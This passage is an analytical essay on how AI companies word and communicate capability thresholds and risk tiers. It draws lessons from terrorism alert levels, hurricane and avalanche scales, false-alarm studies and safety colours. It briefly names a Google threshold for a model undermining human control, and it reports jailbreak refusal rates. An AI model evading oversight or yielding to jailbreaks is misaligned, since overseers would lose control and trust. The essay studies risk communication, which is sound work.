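OpenAI's three dates show why it matters whether a company writes that a model "has" an ability, is "treated as having" it, or "cannot be ruled out" as having it. "Has" is a claim about the model, "treated as having" reports a decision, and "cannot be ruled out" means only that the probability is too high to ignore. No finite test can strictly rule anything out, so the last phrase always depends on a cutoff. Because companies generally don't state the cutoff, the phrase could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance.

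Companies themselves often lose track of these differences. OpenAI first said it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, then wrote on August 7 that it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Webull reported in mid-August that Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed CB-1, but Anthropic's September summary used the word "has" and so stated the crossing as fact.

Under Google's definition, a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when its abilities mean that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. A model could therefore reach this level because its abilities grew, or because Google's tests became so easy that they could no longer show it lacked dangerous abilities.

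The choice of phrase can also decide which rules apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model only "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards. Astra did not fit neatly into either case in August. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and held back its largest planned run until August 28, but continued smaller-scale work. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was unfinished.

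### How likely a crossing has to be

A company that treats a model as over a threshold without being sure needs some idea of how unsure it can be. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the model is really over the threshold. If the developer takes precautions and the model turns out to be under, the precautions were needless and their cost, C, was wasted. If the developer takes none and the model is over, the result is a loss, L, that precautions would have avoided. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of not acting is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

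p > C/(C + L).

If missing a real crossing is 19 times as bad as taking needless precautions, then L = 19C and the cutoff is C/(20C), or 5%.

The fictional model passed 62 of its 100 tasks, and the alert threshold is 75%. To estimate the probability that the model's true pass rate is above the threshold, the developer can start with a flat prior, which treats every true pass rate as equally plausible before the test, and assume that errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The standard error was 8.4 points after allowing for the similarity of tasks built from the same program. The threshold is 13 points, or about 1.55 standard errors, above the score, which gives a probability of about 6%. Since this is more than 5%, the developer treats the model as over the threshold.

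With the naive standard error of 4.9 points, which ignores the similarity of the tasks, the threshold is about 2.7 standard errors away from the model's score. The chance that the model's true score is over the threshold falls to 0.4%, so the developer would treat the same model as under the threshold. Even with the larger standard error, passing 61 tasks instead of 62 would have lowered the chance to 4.9% and reversed the decision.

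A reader who sees only the label will learn that the developer is treating the model as over the threshold, but not that the developer thinks the model is unlikely to have crossed it. That reader will probably assume the model scored near or above 75%.

Doubts about elicitation can matter as much as the standard error. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in four chance that a better setup would raise the score to 70%. At that score, the chance that the model has truly crossed the threshold would be about 26%, so the overall chance rises from 6% to about 11%. Developers who leave out such doubts because they are hard to quantify are in effect giving them a probability of zero.

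The cutoff depends on judgments about the sizes of C and L. OpenAI has given some idea of C for Astra. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, frontier research was delayed, and the safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. L is much harder to estimate, and it shrinks if the precautions would prevent only part of the harm. With L = 9C, the cutoff would be 10%, and the fictional model's 6% would fall below it. With L = 999C, which is easy to defend when the harm is catastrophic, the cutoff would be 0.1%, and the model would be over it on either calculation. A developer using that ratio would treat nearly every capable model as over the threshold, and readers would learn very little from the label about what any of them could do.

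The choice of cutoff also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer and its customers bear the burden of most needless precautions, while the public would suffer most of the harm if a model crossed a threshold unnoticed. A company that counted only its own losses would choose a higher cutoff than the public would want. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could help readers a great deal by publishing a cutoff, or at least a rough probability next to each "cannot rule out".

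An alert threshold already includes a safety margin. The developer set it at 75% because it expects the dangerous ability to appear at some higher score. Applying a 5% cutoff adds a second margin. That may be wise if the first is small, but readers need to know about both.

### When a model crosses a threshold but the risk is low

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became the subject of a dispute about this kind of uncertainty. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial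 part of the speedup, so that continuing the trend would probably bring further acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

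This criticism was fair because the public wording, though accurate about the central estimate, suggested a clear gap where there was almost none. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls its early-warning threshold by July 15, the date the review covers. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

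In its companion assessment of October's pace, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3. If an overestimate by some factor is as likely as an underestimate by the same factor, the chance that the rate more than doubled is just under half. That narrowly misses a "more likely than not" standard but easily meets one that requires only a 5% chance. METR's baseline differs from Anthropic's, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it shows how two honest readers could report opposite results from the same estimate.

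*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had already been crossed. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an observed or expected doubling is enough. But investors who read that Anthropic had "met" a threshold for accelerated progress could easily assume that someone had measured the doubling.

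Crossing this threshold has consequences even if the risk is low. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge its conclusions. A company that is slow to declare that a model has crossed the threshold can therefore delay outside scrutiny.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic revised its definition for automated research in April and July 2026, and its definition for new weapons in May. Under the July definition, the threshold is not crossed if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that other factors might keep slowing progress by as much as AI sped it up, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

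Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, but would like them to honor it anyway. A company shouldn't have to keep a threshold's definition if it knows the definition is bad, but the threshold doesn't commit the company to anything if its definition changes whenever it becomes inconvenient. One remedy would be to report each new model under both the old and new definitions for a while.

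### Limits on risk

A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low, so an alternative is to set limits on risk directly. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines this option. A risk threshold might state, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. This is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm people want to avoid, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably.

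Suppose a developer may add no more than a 0.1% annual chance of a severe cyberattack. Its analysts estimate that a model would add 1% without safeguards and that the safeguards would stop 95% of attacks. The remaining risk would be 0.05%, which is within the limit. If the safeguards stopped only 80% of attacks, the remaining risk would be 0.2%, twice the limit. The 1% estimate could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the developer would have an incentive to prefer the lower figure.

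Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Having regulators decide would also help with the problem of companies counting only their own losses.

This seems right for now, and OpenAI already does part of it. It has quantified severe harm, but it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, without specifying a probability. Even an approximate probability would let outsiders ask whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard to Astra than to earlier models.

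Companies' judgments of acceptable risk also depend on what other companies do. When Google decides whether the risk from misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than that competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Decision makers need to know whether a company that calls a risk "acceptable" means the total risk or only the risk its model adds, because a model can add very little risk to a situation that is already dangerous.

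### Common tiers and ratings for jailbreaks

Companies do not all use the same risk tiers, which makes comparison harder. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies and finds that most describe dangerous capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development plans. The policies contain similar kinds of elements but define the tiers differently. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to define their own risk tiers.

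Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate, and it wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence. But its own experience is an argument against common tiers. It wrote in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it has since stopped listing specific controls for future levels because it considers that too rigid. If regulators had applied Anthropic's 2023 levels to every developer, they might now be enforcing definitions that Anthropic no longer uses.

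A narrower agreement might work better. Companies could keep their own tiers but describe each threshold in the same terms: who receives the help, what they could do without it, and how much harm could result. They would also need to agree on how likely a crossing must be to count. Two companies with identical definitions would still label the fictional model differently if one used a cutoff of 5% and the other required a probability above 50%.

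Companies may find it easier to agree on ratings for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, because testers can often repeat a jailbreak and see what the model provides. OpenAI wrote in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these percentages count a jailbreak that produces a little bad advice the same as one that produces a working attack on a browser. A severity rating could help a decision maker see which kinds still get through.

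## How people read and act on warning levels

A tier is useful to outsiders only if they understand it and can act on it. Governments have published ordered warning levels for terrorism, storms and avalanches for decades, and some of those levels failed in well-documented ways.

### The American color code

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels, each with a color: Low (green), Guarded (blue), Elevated (yellow), High (orange) and Severe (red). Officials meant the level to reflect both how likely a terrorist attack was and how serious it might be. A higher level could bring more police to landmarks and closer monitoring of borders. Officials mostly advised the public to stay vigilant and report anything suspicious.

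By September 2009 the government had changed the level 17 times. It raised the whole country to orange five times, never for much more than a month, and the last of those alerts ended in January 2004. It used red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. It never used green or blue. The Washington Times (2011) reported that by April 2011 the level had stayed at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else for nearly five years.

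"Elevated" (yellow) had become the lowest level in practice, so it no longer signaled anything unusual. The city of Columbus, Georgia, cited the yellow level to justify searching protesters with metal detectors. A federal appeals court replied in 2004 that the country had been on yellow alert for over two and a half years and that this was hardly an exceptional condition.

Reviewers complained early on that the alerts were vague. Agencies usually learned in general terms why the level had changed, but not where or when an attack might come, according to an Office of Justice Programs summary of findings by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO recommended giving the nature, place and time of threats where possible, along with protective advice. The Department of Homeland Security did become more specific, for example by raising the level in August 2004 only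 for financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington. But a congressional commission had already called the system "largely marginalized" in 2003, and the Transparency Policy Project notes that governors and mayors sometimes declined to raise their own levels.

The government also published no criteria for the levels, so outsiders could not check whether a change was justified. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later alleged that senior officials had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 presidential election. Ridge refused, but if he had agreed, the public could not have known whether the alert was politically motivated.

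In 2009 the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force found that the system worked reasonably well for institutions such as police forces and companies, many of which had detailed plans for each level, but did a poor job of giving the public useful and credible information. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colors. They recommended fewer levels, alerts for particular regions or industries, advice on what people could do, and a later explanation of what had happened to the threat. They also found that the level went up more easily than it came down, so they wanted it to return to normal within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

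Even people close to the system could be unsure of the level. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that when the council discussed these findings, one member assumed that most big cities had been at orange since 2001. The chair replied that most of the country was at yellow.

The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began in April 2011 with two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warned of a credible, specific and impending one, as KUNC's *'Elevated' And 'Imminent' Will Replace Color-Coded Terror Alert Levels* (2011) reported. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would summarize the threat, describe what the government was doing and what people could do, and give an end date.

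This answered most of the task force's complaints, but the department then issued no alerts for years. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis on the two systems, described the new one as silent since its inception. The silence could have meant that there were no credible threats or that officials were reluctant to meet such a demanding standard in public. In December 2015 the department issued its first bulletin, a looser notice for trends and general threats, and announced an intermediate level.

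### Britain and France

Britain kept its terrorism threat level secret for years, until August 2006, when it also cut the number of levels from seven to five, according to the Birmingham Post. The UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) defines each level by the likelihood of an attack, from Low ("unlikely") to Critical ("expected imminently"). A second scale, with three response levels, covers protective measures. Security staff choose the response level based on the threat and the vulnerability of a particular site, so a change in the national threat level doesn't automatically change the measures at a given power station. The government tells the public that the threat level requires no specific response from them.

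An episode from the year before shows why it helps to keep the two judgments separate. In June 2005 analysts lowered the threat level because they had no intelligence of a specific plot, and on July 7 suicide bombers attacked London. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The London Bomb Incidents of 7 and 21 July 2005* reports that, according to the Home Secretary, the lower level had not significantly reduced protective measures. The analysts had accurately reported that they knew of no plot, but a reader could easily have taken the lower level to mean that none existed.

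British officials have raised the threat level for international terrorism to Critical four times since 2006, and lowered it within four days each time. But neither this threat level nor the single national one that replaced it in 2019 has ever fallen below Substantial, the middle of the scale. The bottom two levels have gone unused, like green and blue in the United States.

France had the opposite problem at the top of its scale. Its Vigipirate plan ran from white to scarlet, with specific security measures for each color. The level was red almost continuously from July 2005 to February 2014, and moving to scarlet would have meant "blocking the entire country", according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Vigipirate plan*. In 2014 the government replaced the colors with two levels, "vigilance" and "attack alert". In December 2016 it added a third, "attack emergency", for use when an attack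 was imminent or had just happened, as The Local's *'Attack Emergency'* (2016) reported. Officials may avoid declaring a level that commits them to very disruptive measures, even when the danger justifies it.

These histories can't show which reform mattered most, because each government changed several things at once. Experiments with storm and avalanche warnings better isolate how people interpret a warning level.

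### Hurricane categories

The Saffir-Simpson scale places hurricanes in five categories by wind speed alone. Yet wind causes only about 8% of deaths from US hurricanes, while storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) causes 49% and rainfall 27%, according to figures cited in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). Hurricane Florence was a Category 1 when it reached land in 2018, and its floods contributed to 55 deaths. Jennifer Collins, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*'Now is the time'*) that people often use the category to decide whether to evacuate and see no cause for concern when it is low.

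Mol and colleagues tested an alternative hurricane scale on about 4,000 residents of coastal states. The new scale assigns separate categories to wind, surge and rain. The overall category is at least as high as the highest of the three, and it can be higher when two hazards are severe. Each participant read warnings for ten fictional hurricanes, with categories from either the old scale or the new one. Everyone saw the same figures for wind, surge and rain. One storm, modeled on Florence, had winds of 85 miles per hour and 31 inches of rain, and was a Category 1 on the old scale and a Category 5 on the new one.

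After each warning, participants had to name the storm's main hazard. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* reported that those with the old scale averaged 1.3 correct answers out of 10, while those with the new scale averaged 3.7. The new scale helped, but its users still got most answers wrong. Wind was the main hazard in only two of the ten storms, so answering "wind" every time would have scored 2. The old-scale group did worse than that, even though they had the rain and surge figures.

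People with the new scale were also more willing to evacuate when a storm's category was at least two higher on it than on the old scale. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because a bigger number might frighten people even if they didn't know what it measured. The participants were stating what they would do in imaginary storms, and leaving a real home is much harder.

### Avalanche danger levels

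North American avalanche forecasters use five levels: Low, Moderate, Considerable, High and Extreme. The danger rises roughly exponentially, so each step up is bigger than the one before. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which skiers, snowmobilers and other backcountry travelers placed each level on a slider from 0 to 100. In the 3,195 responses analyzed, 65% of participants treated the scale as linear, with roughly equal steps.

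The ski-touring writer davidof (2026) estimates that a Considerable (level 3) day may be 6 to 12 times as risky as a Low (level 1) day, depending partly on whether the snowpack contains a persistent weak layer. By that estimate, someone who thinks level 3 is three times as risky as level 1 would underestimate its risk by a factor of two to four. The estimate is rough, and a slider may not capture how people judge danger on a mountain. Most participants said they avoided the backcountry at the two highest levels however they perceived the scale, so misreading it probably matters most at the middle levels.

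People with the least training and the fewest days in the backcountry depended most on the rating. More than four-fifths of the sample had some avalanche training, so the survey may understate how often ordinary visitors misread the scale.

One experiment suggests that better definitions may not be enough to change how people act. Morgan and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which the polling firm Ipsos Reid tested new descriptions of the avalanche danger levels. People who saw only the new description of Considerable chose safer terrain than people who saw the old one. When the description appeared with the word "Considerable", they went back to their original choices. They seem to have relied more on the familiar word than on the new description. European forecasters are now rewriting the language of their scale while keeping its five levels, according to Avalanche.report's *Join in*.

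Users can act on avalanche warnings without staying at home, which is a great advantage over the old terrorism alerts. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported on a survey of people who went into the backcountry during almost three weeks of increased danger, and 92% of them said avalanche conditions had influenced their plans. Many reported choosing gentler slopes, and 70% said they avoided slopes facing the directions forecasters had singled out. These answers are self-reported, but they describe specific changes that matched specific advice.

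Some weather services issue impact-based warnings, which describe what a storm may do, such as bringing down trees and power lines, alongside or instead of its wind speed. Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018) compared impact-based warnings with wind-speed warnings in a New Zealand survey, *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions and intended protective actions*. People who read about impacts were more concerned and understood the possible consequences better, but they were not clearly more likely to say they would take protective action. Warnings may therefore need one message to explain a danger and another to get people to act on it.

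### False alarms

People often ignore even accurate and forceful warnings. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) recounts that when Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed, although officials had warned of "certain death". One possible reason is that earlier warnings had been false alarms, meaning that no dangerous event followed them. The loss of trust that false alarms may cause is called the cry-wolf effect.

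LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a road-salting game, which LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Needless salting wasted $1,000 (C), while missing a freeze cost $4,000 more than salting would have (L). By the rule C/(C + L), the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%.

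A computer aid advised the students when to salt. For different groups, LeClerc set the aid to advise salting at different probabilities. The road froze on 18 of the 60 nights, which gives these results:

| Lowest chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
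| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Even under the best policy, 64% of warnings were false alarms. A manager who judged the aid only by how often the road froze after a warning would have thought it was badly made. With the cutoff raised to 40%, more than half the warnings were still false, and the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

The cry-wolf effect was modest. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust was 2.33 in the groups with the most false alarms and 2.76 in those with the fewest. The students followed the advice most closely at the 20% and 30% cutoffs and less closely at 10% and 40%, so fewer false alarms did not always mean more compliance. At 40%, they may have noticed that the aid kept missing freezes.

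Some groups saw the probability of freezing next to the advice. Overall, they trusted the forecast more, followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. With the cutoff at 20%, the expected cost of their choices averaged $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for students who had only the advice. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed almost half the gap. Moving the cutoff from 20% to 30% without giving a probability made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decisions.

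*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports similar findings from another game about costly precautions. Probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take the protective action, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. A forecast that combined the two had most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, the researchers found little evidence that explaining how risk figures led to the recommendation could replace giving the figures.

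Students playing for small prizes get quick feedback and face no danger, so field studies are an important check. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. After accounting for other factors, it found that a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

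Other researchers found much less. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, surprisingly, more likely to say they would take shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) also found that people had little idea of the actual rate, but it found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted on a warning.

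Casualties are a more important outcome than stated intentions, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. It's also unclear how false alarms would change people's behavior if they don't know how common false alarms are. False alarms probably do some harm, though less than forecasters often fear, and hiding real danger to avoid them would probably be worse.

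### How far this applies to AI tiers

The American warning levels worked for organizations with plans, but not for the public, which had none. AI tiers will probably have a similar problem. When OpenAI rates a model Critical, its own staff know which safeguards to apply, but someone who runs a hospital's computer network learns only that a dangerous-sounding model exists. A useful notice would tell that person when the model will become available, what kinds of attack it makes easier and which defenses to strengthen first. It could also tell other readers that they don't need to do anything, as the British government does.

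To keep alerts from staying up indefinitely, the American task force wanted the level to fall automatically without fresh intelligence. That remedy doesn't work so well for AI capability tiers. A terrorist plot can end, but a model that can find unknown security flaws in August will normally still be able to in December, and a developer that has stopped testing it has no new reason to think it safe. It would therefore be a mistake for the tier to expire. Safeguards and access can change quickly, so statements about residual risk should carry a review date, as should provisional classifications such as "cannot rule out". OpenAI took 25 days to move from that phrase to a firm judgment about Astra, and it would have helped readers to know at the start when to expect one.

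Tiers can still lose their meaning if every new model is placed in the same one. Once all of a company's leading models are High, the label no longer helps anyone compare them, just as Americans could no longer tell from a yellow alert whether a given week was unusual. Renaming High as the new normal would make this worse by making a serious capability sound ordinary. It would be better to keep the tier and state what the new model can do that the previous one could not.

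Like a hurricane category, a capability tier can mislead because people may read a measure of one component as a measure of total danger. News coverage of Astra made this mistake when it reported a critical capability as a critical risk. The hurricane experiment suggests that putting the missing facts in the next sentence will not prevent this error, since participants had the rain and surge figures and mostly still got the answer wrong. Separate ratings for capability and residual risk, displayed with equal prominence, would probably work better. A single combined score would be harder to justify for AI than for hurricanes. Researchers can check a storm scale against the damage from past storms, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to show how much weight each component deserves.

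The lack of such a record also makes false alarms hard to recognize. If a model is in a high tier and no disaster follows, the tier may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or a small risk may not have led to harm. The public sees the same outcome in each case and may conclude that the company exaggerated.

Cautious cutoffs will also produce many tiers that are too high. The developer treated the fictional model as over its threshold at a probability of about 6%. If it treated 100 such models this way and its probabilities were right, about 94 would be under the threshold. That false-alarm rate of about 94% is far above the 68% in the salting game, so we can't tell from that experiment how people would respond.

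The evidence on probabilities is more encouraging, and suggests that a company should publish its estimate of the chance that a model has crossed a threshold alongside the tier and the precautions. Publishing only the cutoff would be less useful, judging by the follow-up study, in which explanations could not replace the figures. However, the students in the salting game had probabilities based on real weather forecasts, while a developer's estimate would depend partly on guesses about elicitation and test design.

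## Color in risk displays

Warning scales usually have a color for each level, and many readers notice the color before they read the word next to it. Readers also bring expectations from traffic lights, safety signs and weather maps, so a company that colors its AI risk ratings has limited control over what the colors mean to people.

### What the standards prescribe

In the United States, the Z535 series of standards covers safety signs and labels. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the signal word on a product label indicates how serious the hazard is. DANGER, in white on red, means that the hazard will cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it. WARNING, in black on orange (color rule quoted in *ANSI Z535.1*, In Compliance), means that it could cause death or serious injury. CAUTION, in black on yellow, means that it could cause minor or moderate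 injury.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for signs, product labels and public alerts. ISO 3864-1 sets the colors of safety signs (ISO, 2011), and ISO 3864-2 adds a way to grade risks on product labels (ISO, 2016). ISO 22324 covers emergency alerts, and its current edition (ISO, 2022) lightly revises one from 2015. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 19063 : 2024* (2024) is identical to ISO 22324.

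| Color | ANSI product labels | ISO safety signs | ISO product labels | ISO emergency alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | DANGER | Prohibition; fire equipment | High risk | Act immediately |
| Orange | WARNING | Not a safety color | Medium risk | Optional level between yellow and red |
| Yellow | CAUTION | Warning of any hazard | Low risk | Prepare to act |
| Green | Safety instructions | Safe condition, such as an exit | Not a risk level | No action required |
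| Blue | NOTICE (no physical injury involved) | Mandatory action | Not a risk level | Information only |

Wherever these systems have levels, red is above yellow, and none of them uses green for a hazard. They agree on little else. A yellow panel on an ISO product label means low risk, but a yellow triangle on an ISO safety sign can warn of a hot surface, electricity or a biological hazard, regardless of how dangerous the hazard is. A label for a high risk can have both colors, because its red panel contains the yellow general warning triangle.

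ANSI's scale also mixes severity and likelihood. The possible injury is worse at WARNING than at CAUTION, but from WARNING to DANGER the injury stays the same and "could" becomes "will". A reader who sees only a label change from orange to red can't tell that the likelihood changed and the severity didn't. Colors for AI risk could easily hide the same distinction.

The emergency colors are simpler because each one goes with an action. But ISO leaves experts to decide which situations count as dangerous, so two agencies could both follow the standard and use red for very different risks. ISO also reserves gray for when no information is available, allows black or purple for fatal danger, and advises against blue for any hazard level. The American terrorism scale, which was discontinued before this standard existed, used blue for its second-lowest level.

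Conventions also differ between countries. DIN, Germany's standards institute, notes that product labels showing different degrees of risk are common in the United States but not in Germany. Under rules published by Norway's labor inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, red can indicate dangerous behavior, an emergency stop or the location of fire equipment.

### How well readers order the colors

People generally rank red above orange and orange above yellow, but they agree much more about red than about the other two. In *Association of colors with warning signal words*, Griffith and Leonard collected associations and ratings from 261 college students and found little support for the standards' pairings of colors and signal words. They also pointed out that the standards bodies had not based their choice of colors on experiments.

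Blue is a particularly poor choice for a low risk level. In *Perceptions of implied hazard for visual and auditory alerting signals*, the hazard people perceived in flashing blue and yellow lights did not differ significantly overall, and at high flash rates they perceived more hazard in blue. This may be because emergency vehicles in many countries have flashing blue lights. If so, a still blue square on a chart would have less of this effect.

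The ranking of colors also varies between countries. This may be because safety colors acquire their meaning partly through training and repeated exposure, as ISO writes. Translation can also cause problems, since many languages have no word for orange or amber, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. If a company announces an "amber" rating worldwide, some readers may not be able to name the level.

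The most common form of color blindness makes it hard to tell red from green, the opposite ends of the usual scale. ISO recommends adding words, numbers, shapes or symbols, and putting the levels in a fixed order, with danger increasing from left to right or from bottom to top. It also recommends using at most seven colors, and only red, yellow and green when people must judge by color alone. These precautions are sensible, but they come from a committee's guidance, not from a trial with color-blind readers.

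Black-and-white printing can change the apparent order of the levels. ISO suggests screen values for its standard red, yellow and green. The yellow has about 64% of the luminance of white, the green 25% and the red 13%, by the usual formula for luminance, which measures how light a color looks. Yellow would therefore be the lightest in a gray printout, and a reader who took darker shades to mean more danger would rank green ("safe") as more dangerous than yellow ("caution").

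### Crossing a color boundary

Many organizations color the cells of a risk matrix, a grid that places risks by likelihood and impact. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) ran two randomized studies to test whether the colors affect decisions. They asked people to choose between ways of reducing risks, or to state how much they would pay for a reduction. People tended to value a reduction more when it moved a risk from one color to another, which Proto and colleagues call the boundary-crossing effect.

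An AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose it colors annual risks below 0.1% green and those from 0.1% to 1% yellow. One safeguard would reduce the risk of a severe cyberattack from 0.11% to 0.09%. Another that costs the same would reduce the risk of an equally harmful biological attack from 0.9% to 0.5%. The second safeguard removes 20 times as much risk, but only the first turns a yellow cell green.

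Proto and colleagues expected this effect because of fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people often decide by the gist of information rather than its exact details. "It went from yellow to green" is an easy gist to remember. The effect was stronger in people who were good with numbers, and in some results it appeared only in them. This is surprising, since these people should be best at comparing the sizes of two reductions. They may have studied the grid more closely and so paid more attention to its boundaries.

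Sutherland and Protopopescu add in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that highly numerate people are also the most likely to use risk matrices. Most staff who prepare or approve AI risk assessments are probably highly numerate, so a company shouldn't assume that their skill with numbers protects them.

The evidence is preliminary. In conclusions quoted by *Color and Risk Evaluation*, Proto and colleagues report that the effect was not consistent once they included exploratory analyses of reductions at other impact levels. The studies are a good reason to be careful with colored matrices, but a company can't use them to predict how much color will distort a particular decision.

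*Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor*, a small study of 103 people with diabetes, found a different pattern. Of the 31 with the lowest numeracy, 18 said they would act on a high reading when the meter showed it with a color, and 13 when it didn't. The most numerate patients were equally likely to act either way. The two findings are compatible if color adds different information to each display. Color on the meter marks a number as high, which numerate patients already know, while color in a matrix adds a boundary that may have little to do with the size of the risk.

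Proto and colleagues cautiously recommend considering a matrix without color when the aim is to inform people without bias. The bias that color introduces may be useful for persuading people to act, especially if the display communicates an action standard, a level of risk at which people should act.

OpenAI's August precautions for Astra show why a color signal can be useful. A red light on an internal screen would have been a good way to tell staff to start locking the model down, because they had a plan to follow and a delay would have done more harm than a slightly simplified message. A board member or regulator who later asks how strong the evidence was needs the test results, and the color adds no information to them.

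Crossing a color boundary can also have value if the boundary triggers precautions, because it changes what the company must do. But managers may then focus on risks just above a boundary and neglect larger ones far from it. A company can guard against this by showing each safeguard's estimated risk reduction next to the color.

### Whether red itself changes decisions

Red might also make people more cautious when it has no official meaning. Gnambs, Appel and Oeberst (2015), in *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*, tested this in two experiments with German students. In the first, 367 students chose between gambles on a web page with a red or gray headline. In the four choices between two uncertain gains, the red group took the riskier option 2.02 times on average, compared with 2.25 for the gray group. When one of the options was a certain gain, the color made no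 difference.

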